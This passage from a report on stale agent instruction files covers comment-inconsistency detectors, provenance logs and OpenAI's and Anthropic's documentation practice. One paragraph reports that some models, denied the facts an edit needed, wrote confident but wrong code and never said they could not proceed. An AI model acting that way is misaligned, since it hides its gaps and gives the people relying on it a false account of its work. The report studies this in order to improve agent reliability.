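Kiecker and colleagues tested this on 71 Java methods whose documentation developers later corrected, and on the corrected versions. CASCADE found 21% of the inconsistencies, and 88% of its reports were right. In a more realistic mix, with nine consistent methods for each inconsistent one, only 39% of its reports were right. That is still about twice the share for the best alternative they tried, simply asking a language model.

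Precision would fall further in a well-kept project. If 2% of methods had wrong documentation, the tool would find about four of the 20 errors in 1,000 methods and raise 30 to 40 false alarms. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the researchers assumed that most of the "consistent" methods were correct without checking each one. In live projects, the tool found 13 previously unknown inconsistencies, and developers have fixed 10 of them.

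CASCADE can't determine whether the code or the documentation is wrong. Kiecker and colleagues chose only test cases in which the documentation was wrong. An agent that received a CASCADE report and treated the documentation as the specification might change code that works. The researchers did not test the tool's effect on agents.

Another approach is to check comments when the code changes, while both versions are available. A tool by Zhong and colleagues does this for Java methods and reached an F1 score of 89.5%. Its benchmark derives from a dataset with equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent cases, so this tool too would probably be less precise in ordinary work. The tool also rewrites comments, and human judges accepted about 65% of its corrections. This evaluation also tested the tool rather than agents.

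### What a harness could add

A harness could filter out or label old text before the model reads it. Jarmak proposes that retrieved code should enter the context only if the system can tie it to the state of the repository that the agent is about to change. The supporting experiment, by Weng and colleagues, measured how much it helps to have the current code, but it did not test a filter or a label. Dates helped in Murshed's tests of memory, but those tests did not involve code, so a freshness label on code remains a proposal.

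Mohammadi and colleagues propose a more ambitious record, a log with five types of event:

- the agent reads a file, in a particular version
- it takes a fact from that file
- it announces an edit and names the facts, with their versions, on which the edit relies
- a test produces a result
- the agent reverts an edit.

Ordinary logs show the same failed test whether the agent never had a fact, used an obsolete version of it, failed to pass it to a helper agent, or guessed. A more detailed log could show which of these happened.

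So far the log exists only in a simulator, and it does not show what a model remembers from training. An analysis of the log alone wrongly reported that facts were missing in 119 of the 124 simulated runs in which the agent had every fact it needed.

The log also wouldn't reveal most of the stale text described in this report, because it only shows whether a file has changed since the agent read it. In Parcelbook, the log would show that the agent took the test folder from the latest version of AGENTS.md, so the folder would count as current even though that version is wrong.

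Asking agents to report conflicts is much simpler, and agents given Xu and Wu's sentence reported the conflict in every run. Without such a request, reporting depends heavily on the model. Mohammadi and colleagues withheld every fact an edit needed and counted how often agents reported that they could not proceed. Claude Opus did so in eight of eight trials, Fable in six, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. GPT-5 in Codex CLI and GLM-5.2 in another harness never did, and wrote confident but wrong code instead. These trials tested missing facts rather than conflicting ones, but the differences between models are a good reason to ask explicitly.

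Osmani suggests asking agents more broadly to flag anything surprising in the project. This might catch problems nobody thought to list, but it could also produce many unhelpful comments, and Osmani reports no results.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic maintain their documentation

Both companies have published advice based on their own practice, without measuring its effect on agents.

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI began with one large AGENTS.md, which soon filled with outdated rules. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a `docs` folder. An index in that folder lists the verification status of each design document, and CI checks the documents' links, structure and whether they are up to date. A background agent regularly looks for documentation that doesn't match the code and proposes corrections. When written guidance isn't enough, the team turns the rule into an automatic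 check whose error message includes instructions for the agent to fix the problem.

Anthropic advises users to review their instruction files periodically. Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command partly automates this by looking for missing files, commands that don't exist and files that contradict each other. It proposes edits and applies them only if the user agrees. These checks cover descriptions of the repository fairly well, but the documentation doesn't explain how the audit would distinguish an abandoned convention from a goal the code doesn't yet meet.

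A related checkup proposes cutting whatever the agent can work out from the code, such as folder layouts and lists of libraries. It keeps pitfalls, reasons and unusual conventions, which the code can't reveal. Osmani recommends the same. The cuts remove mostly descriptions, which refactors make wrong, but agents may then have to guess, as some did in aghub without the line about the folder.

Anthropic also advises treating CLAUDE.md like code. An Anthropic course recommends keeping it in Git so that colleagues review each change. Anthropic's best-practice guide recommends testing whether an edit changes the agent's behaviour. Few teams will run a controlled experiment, but a maintainer can repeat one typical task before and after an edit.

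The company also advises adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake twice. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) is more cautious. It proposes reviewing the files after agent errors, after changes to the repository and at regular intervals, but recommends checking whether the existing instructions contributed to a failure before adding a new rule. If a stale line caused the mistake, a new rule would leave the file with two contradictory instructions, and Anthropic's documentation says Claude may then pick one arbitrarily.
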